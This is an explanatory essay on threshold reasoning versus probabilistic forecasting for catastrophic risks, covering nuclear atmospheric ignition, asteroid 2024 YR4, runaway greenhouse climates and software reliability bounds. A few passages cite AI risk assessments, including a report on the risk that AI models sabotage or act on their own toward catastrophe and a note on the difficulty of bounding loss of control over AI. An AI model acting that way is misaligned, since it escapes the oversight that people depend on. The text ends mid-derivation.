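# Threshold reasoning and probabilistic forecasting for catastrophic risk

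## Two questions to ask about a catastrophe

Threshold reasoning and probabilistic forecasting are two ways of judging the risk of a catastrophe, such as a reactor accident, an asteroid impact or a loss of control over artificial intelligence. A forecaster estimates how probable the catastrophe is. Someone who uses threshold reasoning asks whether the evidence rules out the catastrophe to a stated standard, without first estimating its probability. Physicists, engineers, climate scientists and AI companies use both methods, sometimes in the same document, and readers can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

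### One experiment, two kinds of answer

Suppose a laboratory has made a new solid fuel and wants to heat a one-tonne block of it. Heat breaks some of the molecules apart, and each broken molecule releases energy that may break others. In an ordinary sample the reaction dies out. The laboratory's chemists suspect that in an unusually pure sample it would become a runaway process, one whose effects feed its own growth strongly enough to keep it going until an outside limit stops it. Here the reaction would stop only when the fuel ran out, and by then the block would have poisoned the city downwind.

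The chemists have heated 300 small samples in a sealed chamber, and none sustained a reaction. A calculation also suggests that a runaway reaction would take far purer fuel than their production line makes, but it depends on a constant that nobody has measured directly.

One question is how likely disaster is. A chemist weighs the tests, the calculation and her experience with similar fuels, and answers one in ten million. That is a point estimate, a single number given as the best judgement of how probable an event is. A colleague with the same papers answers one in ten thousand, though neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

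One question is whether disaster can be excluded. If 1% or more of samples could sustain a reaction, the chance of seeing no reaction in 300 tests would be at most 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The laboratory can therefore state, at the conventional 95% level of confidence, that the chance per sample is below 1%. This is an upper bound, a value that someone has shown the probability does not exceed, given stated assumptions. The true probability may be far lower, or zero. The assumptions here are that the tests were independent, that the big block is made in the same way as the small samples, and that a large piece of fuel behaves like a small one. A critic would challenge the last assumption first, because energy leaks out through the surface of a small piece and a large piece keeps more of it. If the critic is right, the laboratory can no longer claim the 1% bound for the big block, even if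 its arithmetic is correct.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on the exclusion standard, which is the level of evidence needed to treat a catastrophe as ruled out in a decision. The standard can be verbal ("beyond reasonable doubt") or numerical. Suppose the city's safety office sets it at one in a million. The first chemist's estimate is ten times lower than that, but the laboratory's bound is ten thousand times higher. She would therefore say that disaster is very unlikely but that the laboratory has not excluded it.

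How much new evidence matters also depends on which question you ask. It would take about three million clean tests to bring the bound down to one in a million. Measuring the missing constant might do it in an afternoon, if the result showed that the line can't reach a purity that would sustain the reaction. The same measurement would hardly change the first chemist's estimate, because she already believed this.

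An exclusion claim is still a claim about probability. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe and *s* is the exclusion standard, the forecaster claims that *p* = 0.0000001, while someone who claims exclusion says only that *p* ≤ *s*, given his assumptions. He does not need to estimate *p* to show that it is no higher than *s*. Similarly, a driver can know that a lorry is under a bridge's weight limit without weighing it, by adding the heaviest load that will fit to the weight of the empty lorry. A person who calls a disaster "impossible for practical purposes" also claims that *p* is below some *s*, but does not state what *s* is.

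In real assessments too, people can believe a conclusion that the evidence presented doesn't demonstrate. In a February 2026 report, the AI company Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, automating research and development was very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. The report had drawn on a survey about use of the model inside the company, which METR considered too small and too coarsely worded to provide much evidence. METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its later tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original report.

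### A standard of evidence and a critical point

"Threshold" has two meanings in this subject, and the fuel example contains both. The safety office's one in a million is an exclusion standard. People chose it and people can change it. The purity at which the fuel begins to sustain its own reaction is a critical point, the value of a system's parameters at which a self-limiting process becomes a runaway one. It is a fact about the fuel, and it would be the same if the city had no safety office. (Engineers often locate such a point by the feedback gain, the further change that each unit of change produces.)

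Social processes can also have critical points. While only a few depositors withdraw their money, a bank pays them and the others stay calm. Once each withdrawal frightens more than one other depositor into withdrawing, the run grows until the bank closes or a lender steps in. Climate scientists call these tipping points, and the legal scholar Daniel Farber discusses several in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022), including the collapse of West Antarctic ice.

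"We are below the threshold" is therefore ambiguous. A chemist might mean that the fuel is less pure than the critical purity, or that the probability of a runaway is under one in a million. Either can be true without the other. A fuel may be below its critical purity even though nobody can show it, and a safety office may in good faith approve a fuel that is above it.

Both questions apply when someone argues that a system is safe because it cannot reach its critical point, since they must then decide how much margin to demand. If the critical purity is calculated to be 99%, give or take two percentage points, a production line that never exceeds 98% could still reach the critical point, while one that never exceeds 80% has a wide margin. People sometimes deliberately set a warning threshold below the dangerous level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's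 Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed an early warning threshold, but still agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### When nobody knows the odds

The second question is needed because many probability estimates have neither a well-tested theory nor a long record behind them, for reasons the economist Frank Knight explained a century ago. Someone trained in probability might object that the question is superfluous, since the chemist who believes the chance is one in ten million can compare that with one in a million and call the disaster excluded. That comparison is enough if her estimate has the support of such a theory or record.

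Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. With risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fire insurance. They cannot form such a group under uncertainty, because the situation is too close to unique. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory. There are too few similar decisions to tabulate, so he makes an estimate and then judges how far to trust it. Knight thought the difference was one of degree, since every situation resembles others to some extent.

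Knight also added a caveat that weakens the case for threshold reasoning. He held that for a person facing one isolated case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. The person turns an opinion into a fraction and acts on it. He doubted that sensible people treat many cases as truly isolated, but he made an exception for decisions that stake one's whole fortune or life. A possible global catastrophe looks a lot like that exception, so on Knight's account a lone decision-maker might do as well with her best number as with anything else. The caveat matters less when several people have to decide together. The two chemists' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, and they have no track record to show whose judgement is better. They can still agree on a bound if both accept its assumptions.

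Philosophers and statisticians have since developed imprecise probability, a formal way to record this sort of ignorance using a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens the set to a committee in which each member gives an event one exact probability. The lowest and highest of these are the event's lower and upper probabilities.

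The standard illustration is an urn of ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, and the probability of drawing blue is somewhere from 0 to 2/3. Someone who had to give a single number for blue would probably say 1/3 by symmetry, the same number as for red, even though only the probability of red is known. Many people prefer to bet on the known probability. They would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. Some theorists interpret these choices as reasonable caution about unknown odds. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein give a more deflationary explanation, that people choose as if whoever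 offers the bet may have rigged it.

Whether a disaster can be excluded depends on its upper probability. If the chemists form a committee with estimates ranging from one in ten million to one in ten thousand, some members put the disaster's probability below the safety office's standard and others put it above. The committee has therefore not excluded the disaster, whatever its average estimate. Upper probabilities cannot simply be added. Blue and yellow each have an upper probability of 2/3, and the probability of drawing one or the other is exactly 2/3. Adding their upper probabilities would give 4/3, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

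The urn example understates the uncertainty people can face, because everyone knows which colours are in the urn. Farber points out that when two models of a situation have completely different implications, people probably do not understand the situation, and the truth may differ from both, as if the urn could also contain green balls. The modern name for this condition is deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the full list of outcomes. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the research organisation RAND, also includes disagreement over how to value the outcomes.

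Some hazards are more deeply uncertain than others. In *Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson distinguishes four levels of uncertainty. At the mildest level, people know the probability of a catastrophe. At the second, they know only that it is more or less likely than something else. At the third, they know only that it could happen, and at the fourth, they have not thought of it. He places asteroid impacts at the mildest level and counts artificial intelligence among the hazards without precise probabilities. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, discusses the prospect that AI systems will speed up their own improvement. She thinks it is hard to bound the risk of losing control of AI with any confidence, even over a period of months.

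### What "not excluded" and "ruled out" mean

Failing to exclude an event does not make it likely. Before the laboratory heats its first sample, the upper bound is 100% because nothing has been tested, and it would be the same for any other imagined disaster.

The asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 metres across, shows the same thing with well-understood odds. On 27 January 2025 its computed chance of hitting the Earth passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network alerts the United Nations. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) records that the network sent its first formal warning two days later. The chance peaked at a little over 3%, according to Parolari's *Un asteroide de 60 metros volverá a acercarse en 2032* (2026), and the chance of a hit on the Moon later reached 4.3%. Even at the peak, the odds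 were about 30 to 1 that the asteroid would miss the Earth. The warning was still correct, because the standard for sending it was a 1% chance of impact and astronomers could not get their estimate below that.

It was normal for the probability to climb to 3% before astronomers ruled out an impact. They compute a region of space through which the asteroid might pass. As better measurements shrink that region, the Earth takes up a larger share of it and the probability rises, as long as the Earth remains inside. Once the region no longer includes the Earth, the probability drops sharply. A point estimate can therefore rise even as new measurements bring astronomers closer to ruling out an impact.

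Scientists describe some events as both "unlikely" and "not ruled out". Farber quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, as saying that futures with warming beyond its "very likely" range are "by definition extremely unlikely" but "cannot be ruled out". The panel uses "extremely unlikely" to mean a probability of 5% or less, which a safety engineer would consider very large even though a forecaster would consider it small. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) similarly judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's AI models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

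Everyday words can obscure whether a disaster is likely or merely possible. Michael Mauboussin's team asked 1,700 people to put percentages on common phrases, and *Words of estimative probability* reports their answers. For "real possibility", the middle 90% of answers ran from 20% to 80%. An official who calls a disaster a real possibility because it can't be ruled out may mean a one-in-a-thousand chance, while half the audience takes it to mean about 50%.

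A failed exclusion still has some value as evidence. If a capable team had the instruments to prove the fuel safe, expected to do so and failed, the first chemist should raise her estimate of the risk somewhat. The more easily the team should have succeeded if the fuel were safe, the more she should raise it.

The opposite mistake is to read "ruled out" as a probability of zero. Three million clean tests would satisfy the safety office, but the probability could still be as high as one in a million, and no finite number of tests would show that it is zero. Under the usual rule for learning from evidence, the new probability of an event is the old probability of the event and the evidence together, divided by the old probability of the evidence. If the event starts at zero, the numerator is zero whatever the evidence, so a chemist who meant zero literally could not revise it even after seeing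 the block on fire.

Evidence can also rule out a catastrophe for only a limited period. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, reports that positions measured by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 rule out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years. The asteroid passes near the Earth roughly every four years, and astronomers will need further analysis to rule out an impact beyond the period already covered.

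## Showing that a process cannot run away

The laboratory's fuel is hypothetical, but physicists have seriously considered whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere and whether warming could boil away a planet's oceans. An analyst can sometimes rule out such a runaway by showing that the process loses more than it gains in every state it could reach.

### How a feedback loop grows

Suppose that each molecule that breaks apart in the fuel releases enough energy to break *g* others, on average. The number *g* is the feedback gain. If a burner breaks 1,000 molecules and *g* is 0.5, those molecules break 500 more, the 500 break another 250, and the total approaches 2,000. In general, an initial change of one unit grows to

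*S* = 1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + …

Everything after the 1 is *g* times the whole series. So *S* = 1 + *gS*, which gives

*S* = 1/(1 − *g*)

The formula holds only while *g* is below one. At exactly one, each round adds as much as the round before and the total grows without limit. Above one, each round adds more. (Real fuel runs out eventually, which the formula ignores.)

A gain of 0.5 therefore doubles the initial change, a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by 10, and a gain of 0.99 multiplies it by 100. An error in measuring the gain matters far more when the gain is near 1 than when it is well below 1, as the table shows for an error of 0.1 in either direction.

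| Measured gain | Total if the true gain is 0.1 lower | Total if the measurement is right | Total if the true gain is 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 10 | no limit |

A scientist who measures a gain of 0.9, give or take 0.1, can tell that the initial change will grow at least fivefold, but not whether it will stop growing.

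Epidemiologists meet the same critical point when the reproduction number, the average number of people whom each case infects, reaches one. If it is 0.8, each traveller who brings the disease into a country leads to five cases on average, counting the traveller. Nuclear engineers use the multiplication factor, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the generation before. A power reactor runs steadily when the factor is one, and engineers use the formula to approach that point safely. They put a neutron source in the core and watch the neutron count climb as the factor rises. The reciprocal of the count falls towards zero, so they can see roughly where the critical point lies before they get there. (Related equations appear in models of AI research that speeds itself up.)

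A process above the critical point can still die out by chance. If each case infects two others on average, and the number varies according to a Poisson distribution, an outbreak that begins with one person dies out about 20% of the time, so a single outbreak that dies out is weak evidence that the disease cannot spread.

Far below the critical point, it can be easier to rule out a runaway than to forecast what the process will do. The chemists would need to know the gain, how many molecules the burner breaks, and how much poison each one releases to forecast the damage from heating the fuel. They can rule out a runaway just by showing that the gain stays below one, and they can deliberately overestimate anything they have not measured. If the true gain is 0.01 and they overestimate it as 0.3, they are off by a factor of thirty but can still rule out a runaway because 0.3 is below one.

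Near the critical point they lose that freedom, because almost any overestimate takes the gain past one. They then have to measure the gain accurately, as the forecaster does. Watching the process for a while may not help much. With a gain of 0.99, an initial change of one unit grows to about 10.5 after ten rounds, and with a gain of 1.01 it grows to about 11.6. Those totals would be hard to tell apart in a noisy experiment, but the first will never exceed 100, while the second will keep growing without limit.

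The gain may also change as the process grows. An epidemic slows as it runs short of people to infect, while a large piece of fuel keeps more of its heat than a small one. A gain below one at the start therefore does not rule out a runaway. The analyst has to show that the gain stays below one at every size and temperature the process could reach.

### Climate sensitivity and the long tail

For decades, climate scientists have studied a system whose gain is uncomfortably close to one. They want to know its climate sensitivity, or how much the Earth's average surface temperature would eventually rise if carbon dioxide stayed at double its preindustrial level. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) proposes an explanation for why the range of estimates had barely narrowed in thirty years, despite much better computers and observations.

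Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C. A warmer planet radiates more heat to space, roughly 3.3 watts per square metre for each degree, and so it comes back into balance. But warm air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. Melting ice exposes darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight, and clouds change as well. The feedback gain is the share of the extra outgoing heat that these effects cancel. Roe and Baker follow the usage of electronics, in which this share is the "feedback factor" and "gain" means the total amplification, but the arithmetic is the same:

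warming = 1.2°C / (1 − *g*)

Most estimates of climate sensitivity at the time lay between 2 and 4.5°C, which corresponds to a *g* of about 0.4 to 0.73.

When the amplification is 1/(1 − *g*), a small error in *g* produces an error in the amplification that is larger by the square of the amplification, so about nine times larger when the amplification is threefold. Roe and Baker illustrate how this turns a symmetrical uncertainty about the gain into an uncertainty about warming with a long tail on the hot side. They use a normal curve for the gain, centred on 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13, values typical of climate models. The curve puts 95% of its probability between gains of about 0.4 and 0.9, which correspond to warming of 2°C and more than 12°C, with even odds of being above or below 3.4°C.

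In the two sets of climate models that Roe and Baker used, the largest feedback was not the most uncertain. Water vapour (combined with the way air temperature falls with height) contributed 0.31 or 0.42 to the gain, with a standard deviation of 0.04 or 0.06. Clouds contributed 0.17 or 0.22, but with a standard deviation of 0.11 or 0.12. Since the contributions add up to the total gain, anyone who wants to show that the total is below one has to bound the cloud contribution as well.

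Roe and Baker concluded that foreseeable research would do little to narrow the forecast. If scientists kept the central estimate of 0.65 but halved the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.10, the probability of warming between 4.5 and 8°C would stay at about 18% on Roe and Baker's formula. Better measurements would reduce the probability in the extreme tail but also concentrate it nearer the middle, and in this interval the two effects roughly cancel.

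If the same research reduced the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.10, the share of the normal curve at a gain of one or more would fall from about 4% to about 0.02%. Neither number is a sound estimate of the chance of a runaway climate. Roe and Baker assumed a normal curve because it is customary and convenient, and such a curve would put some probability above one even if physics forbade it. They label gains of one or more "unphysical". A measured curve of this kind can show that a runaway is improbable if it has the right shape, but nobody has measured its far tail.

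They also checked whether the feedbacks might weaken as the planet warms, which would cut off the tail. The changes they examined in heat emission and water vapour would lower the gain by only 0.01 or 0.02, and would have to be about 25 times as strong to remove the lopsidedness. The formula also doesn't show where a climate with a gain of one would end up. *Feedback in climate* (2011), a post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, recommends treating a gain of one as a bifurcation point, where the present state gives way to another. To find that other state, scientists need to know how the feedbacks behave far from today's temperature.

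### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists on the Manhattan Project had to estimate a gain in conditions that nobody had ever produced. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released by fusion might then heat more air until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theorists, thought this very unlikely. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations, and he said in 1982 that he had not believed the idea "from the first minute". But according to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), the physicists could not rule out ignition before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

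The fullest calculation from the period is a secret report from August 1946, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller himself. They started from the condition that the burning can spread only if the reactions in each newly heated region of air produce energy faster than the region loses it. If the losses are greater at every temperature, the air has no ignition point. Wherever their knowledge was uncertain, they chose to exaggerate the danger.

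They began with the energy produced. They treated collisions between two nitrogen nuclei as the main threat, because nitrogen makes up most of the air and its nuclei are easier to break up than those of oxygen. The most energetic of the likely reactions yields a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), and they assumed that every reaction released this much. How often the nuclei fuse depends on the cross-section, the effective size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. Nobody had measured it, so they used the full geometric size of the nuclei, about two barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), which meant that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse. They calculated one version with this cross-section at all energies and another with a smaller cross-section at low energies, where the electric repulsion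 between the nuclei keeps most of them apart.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller then calculated the energy losses. Fast nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons. The electrons swerve as they fly past nuclei and give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The electrons stay cooler than the nuclei, and the cooler they are, the less they radiate. For each temperature of the nuclei, the physicists therefore had to find the electron temperature at which the electrons gain energy from the nuclei as fast as they lose it as X-rays.

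The safety factor was the ratio of energy lost to energy produced. It was enormous at moderate temperatures but fell as the air got hotter, because fusion speeds up steeply with temperature. It reached its lowest value, about 1.6, just above a temperature of 10 MeV, or somewhat more than 100 billion degrees. Even at that point, the reactions would replace only about 62% of the energy that the air was losing. This percentage corresponds to the gain in the simple loop, and the burning could sustain itself only if it reached 100%.

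The safety factor of 1.6 understates the margin of safety, because the physicists had exaggerated the cross-section and the energy of each reaction. It also applied only at a temperature that no bomb could give to enough air. The alpha particles from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air, so they would escape a smaller hot region before sharing their energy with it. To heat a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to burn more than a million kilograms of fissile material completely and put all the energy into the air. In an article published five months before the secret report, Bethe put the actual temperature of the air around an atomic bomb at about a million degrees, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than 10 MeV. In a very large hot region, the X-rays would also collide with fast electrons on the way out and carry off more energy, which raises the safety factor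 where it would otherwise be lowest.

The physicists acknowledged gaps in their argument. Their energy balance assumed that the burning would spread in a fairly simple way, and they mentioned a "distant probability" that some more complicated kind of burning could keep itself going. They also noted that a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through ground shock and radioactive contamination. Showing that a process can't run away puts no useful limit on the harm if even a small amount of it is deadly. The physicists found it "unreasonable to expect" that the nitrogen reaction would spread, and thought unlimited spread less likely still. But because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support, they called further work highly desirable.

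Bethe (1946), writing for the public, based his argument on the temperatures that bombs really produce and found far larger margins. He calculated that even at 20 million degrees, which is hotter than a bomb and was his figure for the centre of an ordinary star, the most probable reactions in water would replace at most one part in 10²⁶ of the lost heat. The Sun can sustain its reactions because its size traps the radiation, whereas heat escapes quickly from a small hot region of water or air.

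Bethe also answered the objection that this reasoning extrapolated too far from existing knowledge. Physicists should be careful about extrapolating to higher energies, he wrote, because new phenomena may appear there, but the nuclei around a bomb collide at energies below those of ordinary laboratory experiments. The theory for low energies had agreed with every measurement. The main danger was an undiscovered resonance, a particular energy at which nuclei react much more readily than usual. Even when he assumed the strongest possible resonance, his estimate fell many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. He added that stars contain the elements of air and water at much higher temperatures and do not explode. He admitted that this was weaker evidence, since astronomers' estimates of the temperatures inside stars were themselves partly theoretical.

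Bethe limited his conclusion to bombs that existed or that someone had designed on paper. He thought future bombs would probably be safe too, but that a new calculation was "absolutely essential" before anyone tested one. Thermonuclear bombs, which get much of their energy from fusion, soon released hundreds of times as much energy as Trinity. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke report that, for security reasons, nobody directly told the young physicists there why the data mattered. The measured probability of fusion was lower than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed from the geometric size of the nuclei, which confirmed that their assumption was pessimistic.

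In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley raised the question again, warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* of an "ultimate catastrophe". The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, redid the calculation with modern methods, and its director described the results in a letter, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel 1975). Physicists had measured the relevant cross-sections by then, but the Livermore scientists used exaggerated values. They set the nitrogen cross-section at five times the geometric size at high energies and the others at ten to a thousand times their measured values. In their simulation of a 375-megaton explosion, the reactions in the air stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. In the simple loop, a total of 1.025 times the initial change corresponds to a gain of about 0.024.

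For the ocean, they simulated a 500-megaton explosion in water with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily. Fusion in the water added 0.006% to the explosion's energy. Fusion did not spread even in a simulated ocean of pure heavy water. Batzel concluded that it was "completely impossible" for the atmosphere or the sea to sustain such reactions.

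His wording is much stronger than the "unreasonable to expect" of 1946, and he had better reasons for it. The measurements removed the largest unknown, and the simulations included the heating and cooling of the air, which the earlier physicists had approximated. Another physicist had proposed a further chain of reactions as more dangerous, but in the simulations it died out as well. The weapons designers had an interest in the answer, but they stated their assumptions, so a sceptic could look for one that was not pessimistic enough.

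### Where "three in a million" came from

Many popular accounts of this episode include a probability of catastrophe. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, had discussed Teller's fear with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in the summer of 1942. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for the magazine *American Weekly*. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) relates her account, in which Compton had decided to stop the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower.

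It is hard to see how the physicists could have calculated such a probability. The 1946 report compares the rates at which energy is produced and lost, and finds that the loss is larger. This comparison cannot yield a probability because none of its inputs are probabilities. To get one, the physicists would have had to assign a probability to each possible value of the nitrogen cross-section, then add up the probabilities of the values large enough to ignite the air. Instead, they chose a single value that they thought was too high. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, found nothing in the report resembling an estimate of risk, nor any result from which someone could derive one.

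In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through the physicist Kurt Gottfried. Bethe replied that the 1946 analysis was definitive and allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities, because no plausible event could produce the conditions for ignition. He suggested that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head", and he called it "far, far too large".

Bethe could consistently call Compton's figure of three in a million too large and also say that nobody can speak meaningfully of a probability. He was confident that the probability was far below that figure, but he thought the analysis gave no way to say what it was.

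Neither man's testimony is ideal, because Compton's comes from an interview fourteen years after Trinity and Bethe's reached Kent second-hand after more than half a century. The wartime physicists also worked from earlier calculations than those in the 1946 report, and Compton may have had some informal estimate in mind. Kent thinks Buck probably reported Compton accurately, because he never corrected her even though her story made him look as if he had gambled with the human race.

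If he did, the three-in-a-million figure reflects his exclusion standard and is little evidence about the physics. Even as a standard, it fits awkwardly with the rest of the interview. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to "run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". Taken literally, that rules out even a three-in-a-million chance. It is also a little suspicious that the calculated risk came out just under the limit, since a calculation with such large margins should have put it either far below the limit or not below it at all.

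In one sense, the catastrophe did have a probability in 1945. The physicists might have made a mistake or relied on a wrong theory, and a person could reasonably put odds on that. But those odds would have to come from experience of how often such arguments fail, not from the energy balance.

### The runaway greenhouse

Researchers can also assess whether the Earth could lose its oceans to a runaway greenhouse by comparing energy gained with energy lost, but the result has been less reassuring than it was for the bomb. A planet's temperature stays steady because a hotter surface radiates more heat to space. In a hot, wet atmosphere, however, water vapour becomes so thick that heat can escape only from a high layer whose temperature depends on the properties of water and hardly at all on the temperature of the ground. The outgoing heat therefore reaches a limit. If the planet absorbs more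 energy from sunlight than it can radiate, it keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated and the surface is at roughly 1,100°C, hot enough to glow at wavelengths that steam lets through. Planetary scientists think this probably happened to Venus.

This limit gives a physical meaning to the gain of one in Roe and Baker's formula. Near today's temperatures, each degree of warming still sends some extra heat to space, although feedbacks reduce the amount, but at the limit an extra degree sends none. A scientist can therefore look for the critical point by calculating the limit and comparing it with the sunlight the Earth absorbs, instead of guessing at the tail of a curve.

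*The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012), a review by Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson, considers whether human emissions could cause a runaway greenhouse. Carbon dioxide warms the surface, but it has little direct effect on the limit on how much heat the planet can radiate to space, or on how much sunlight reaches the planet. Goldblatt and Watson judged that adding carbon dioxide was unlikely to cause a full runaway even in principle, and that almost all the evidence supported this conclusion. They could not completely rule out a jump to a much warmer climate short of a full runaway, because scientists poorly understood hot, steamy atmospheres, especially their clouds. An analysis of the gain near today's temperature would not reveal such a jump. *Habitability of waterworlds* (2015), Goldblatt's study of planets with atmospheres of pure water vapour, considers a planet that can have more than one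 stable climate under the same sunlight, so that a large enough push could move it from one to another.

More detailed modelling at first made a runaway greenhouse harder to rule out. *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates* (Goldblatt and colleagues, 2013) recalculated how water vapour absorbs radiation, using a newer and fuller catalogue of the wavelengths involved. It found that a steam atmosphere would absorb 294 watts of sunlight per square metre but could shed at most 282, less than earlier models had suggested. (The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre today, partly because clouds and ice reflect much of the rest.) On these figures, a steam-covered Earth at its present distance from the Sun would stay steam-covered.

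The safety factor, calculated as in 1946, is 282 divided by 294, or 0.96. The bomb physicists could assume the worst about nitrogen and still find losses greater than gains, but a climate scientist who leaves out clouds and assumes air saturated with water finds losses smaller than gains. Goldblatt and colleagues still thought that human emissions were probably too small to cause a runaway, because the real Earth has reflective clouds and regions of dry air. An exclusion argument would have to show that the Earth keeps both as it warms.

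Three-dimensional models can represent regional differences that a calculation for a single column of air leaves out. In the tropics, moist air rises in some places and dry air sinks in others. Heat escapes easily through the dry regions, which the climate scientist Raymond Pierrehumbert compared to radiator fins in 1995. *Delayed onset of runaway and moist greenhouse climates for Earth* (2014), by Eric Wolf and Brian Toon, used such a model to simulate the Earth as the Sun slowly brightens. The simulated planet stayed out of a runaway with sunlight about 15% stronger than today's, a level the Sun will take around 1.5 billion years to reach. This wide margin makes a runaway from carbon dioxide look remote, but it depends on how well the model represents clouds at temperatures that no one has observed on Earth. Clouds were already the least certain feedback in the models that Roe and Baker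 examined for a few degrees of warming.

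## Bounding a risk from disasters that have not happened

When nobody can show that a runaway process would die out, an analyst has to estimate how often it would start. The evidence is usually a record of times it could have started but did not, such as the fuel laboratory's 300 clean tests. Engineers have applied the same arithmetic to aircraft software, and physicists have applied it to collisions between atomic nuclei.

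### What a clean record can show

Suppose that each of *n* independent trials has the same unknown probability *p* of failing. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

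*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the laboratory's 1% bound for 300 clean tests, and a bound of one in a million for three million. Raising the confidence level to 99% only raises the bound from about 3/*n* to about 4.6/*n*. A bound ten times lower takes ten times as many trials.

The 95% means that if *p* were above the bound, fewer than one in twenty such test programmes would record no failures. It is not the probability that *p* lies below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior distribution for *p*.

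For a machine that runs continuously, hours take the place of trials. With a constant failure rate λ, the chance of running for *T* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*T*), and the 95% upper bound on the rate after such a run is about 3/*T*. A common standard for the most critical systems on airliners is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this standard would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years. If one of them failed, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. Even that requirement is too lenient if the programmers then correct the fault, because the corrected program is a new one with no test record of its own.

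Two 1993 papers examined whether engineers could get round this problem. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method would let them do so. Engineers can remove faults as they find them and extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures, but this still takes far too much testing. They can also have separate teams write the same program and run the versions together. If two versions each fail in one run out of 100,000, and fail independently, both will fail in only one run out of ten billion. About 300,000 clean runs of each version would then seem to be enough. But programmers may find the same parts of a problem hard and make the same mistakes, so engineers have to show that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli found that an experiment to show this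 would be impractical because it would take as long as testing the combined system directly.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a clean test. Suppose she starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then watches a program run for *T* hours without failing. Her new probability density for the rate is *T*e^(−λ*T*). To find the chance that the program will run for another *T* hours, she averages e^(−λ*T*) over that density:

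∫ *T*e^(−2λ*T*) dλ = 1/2

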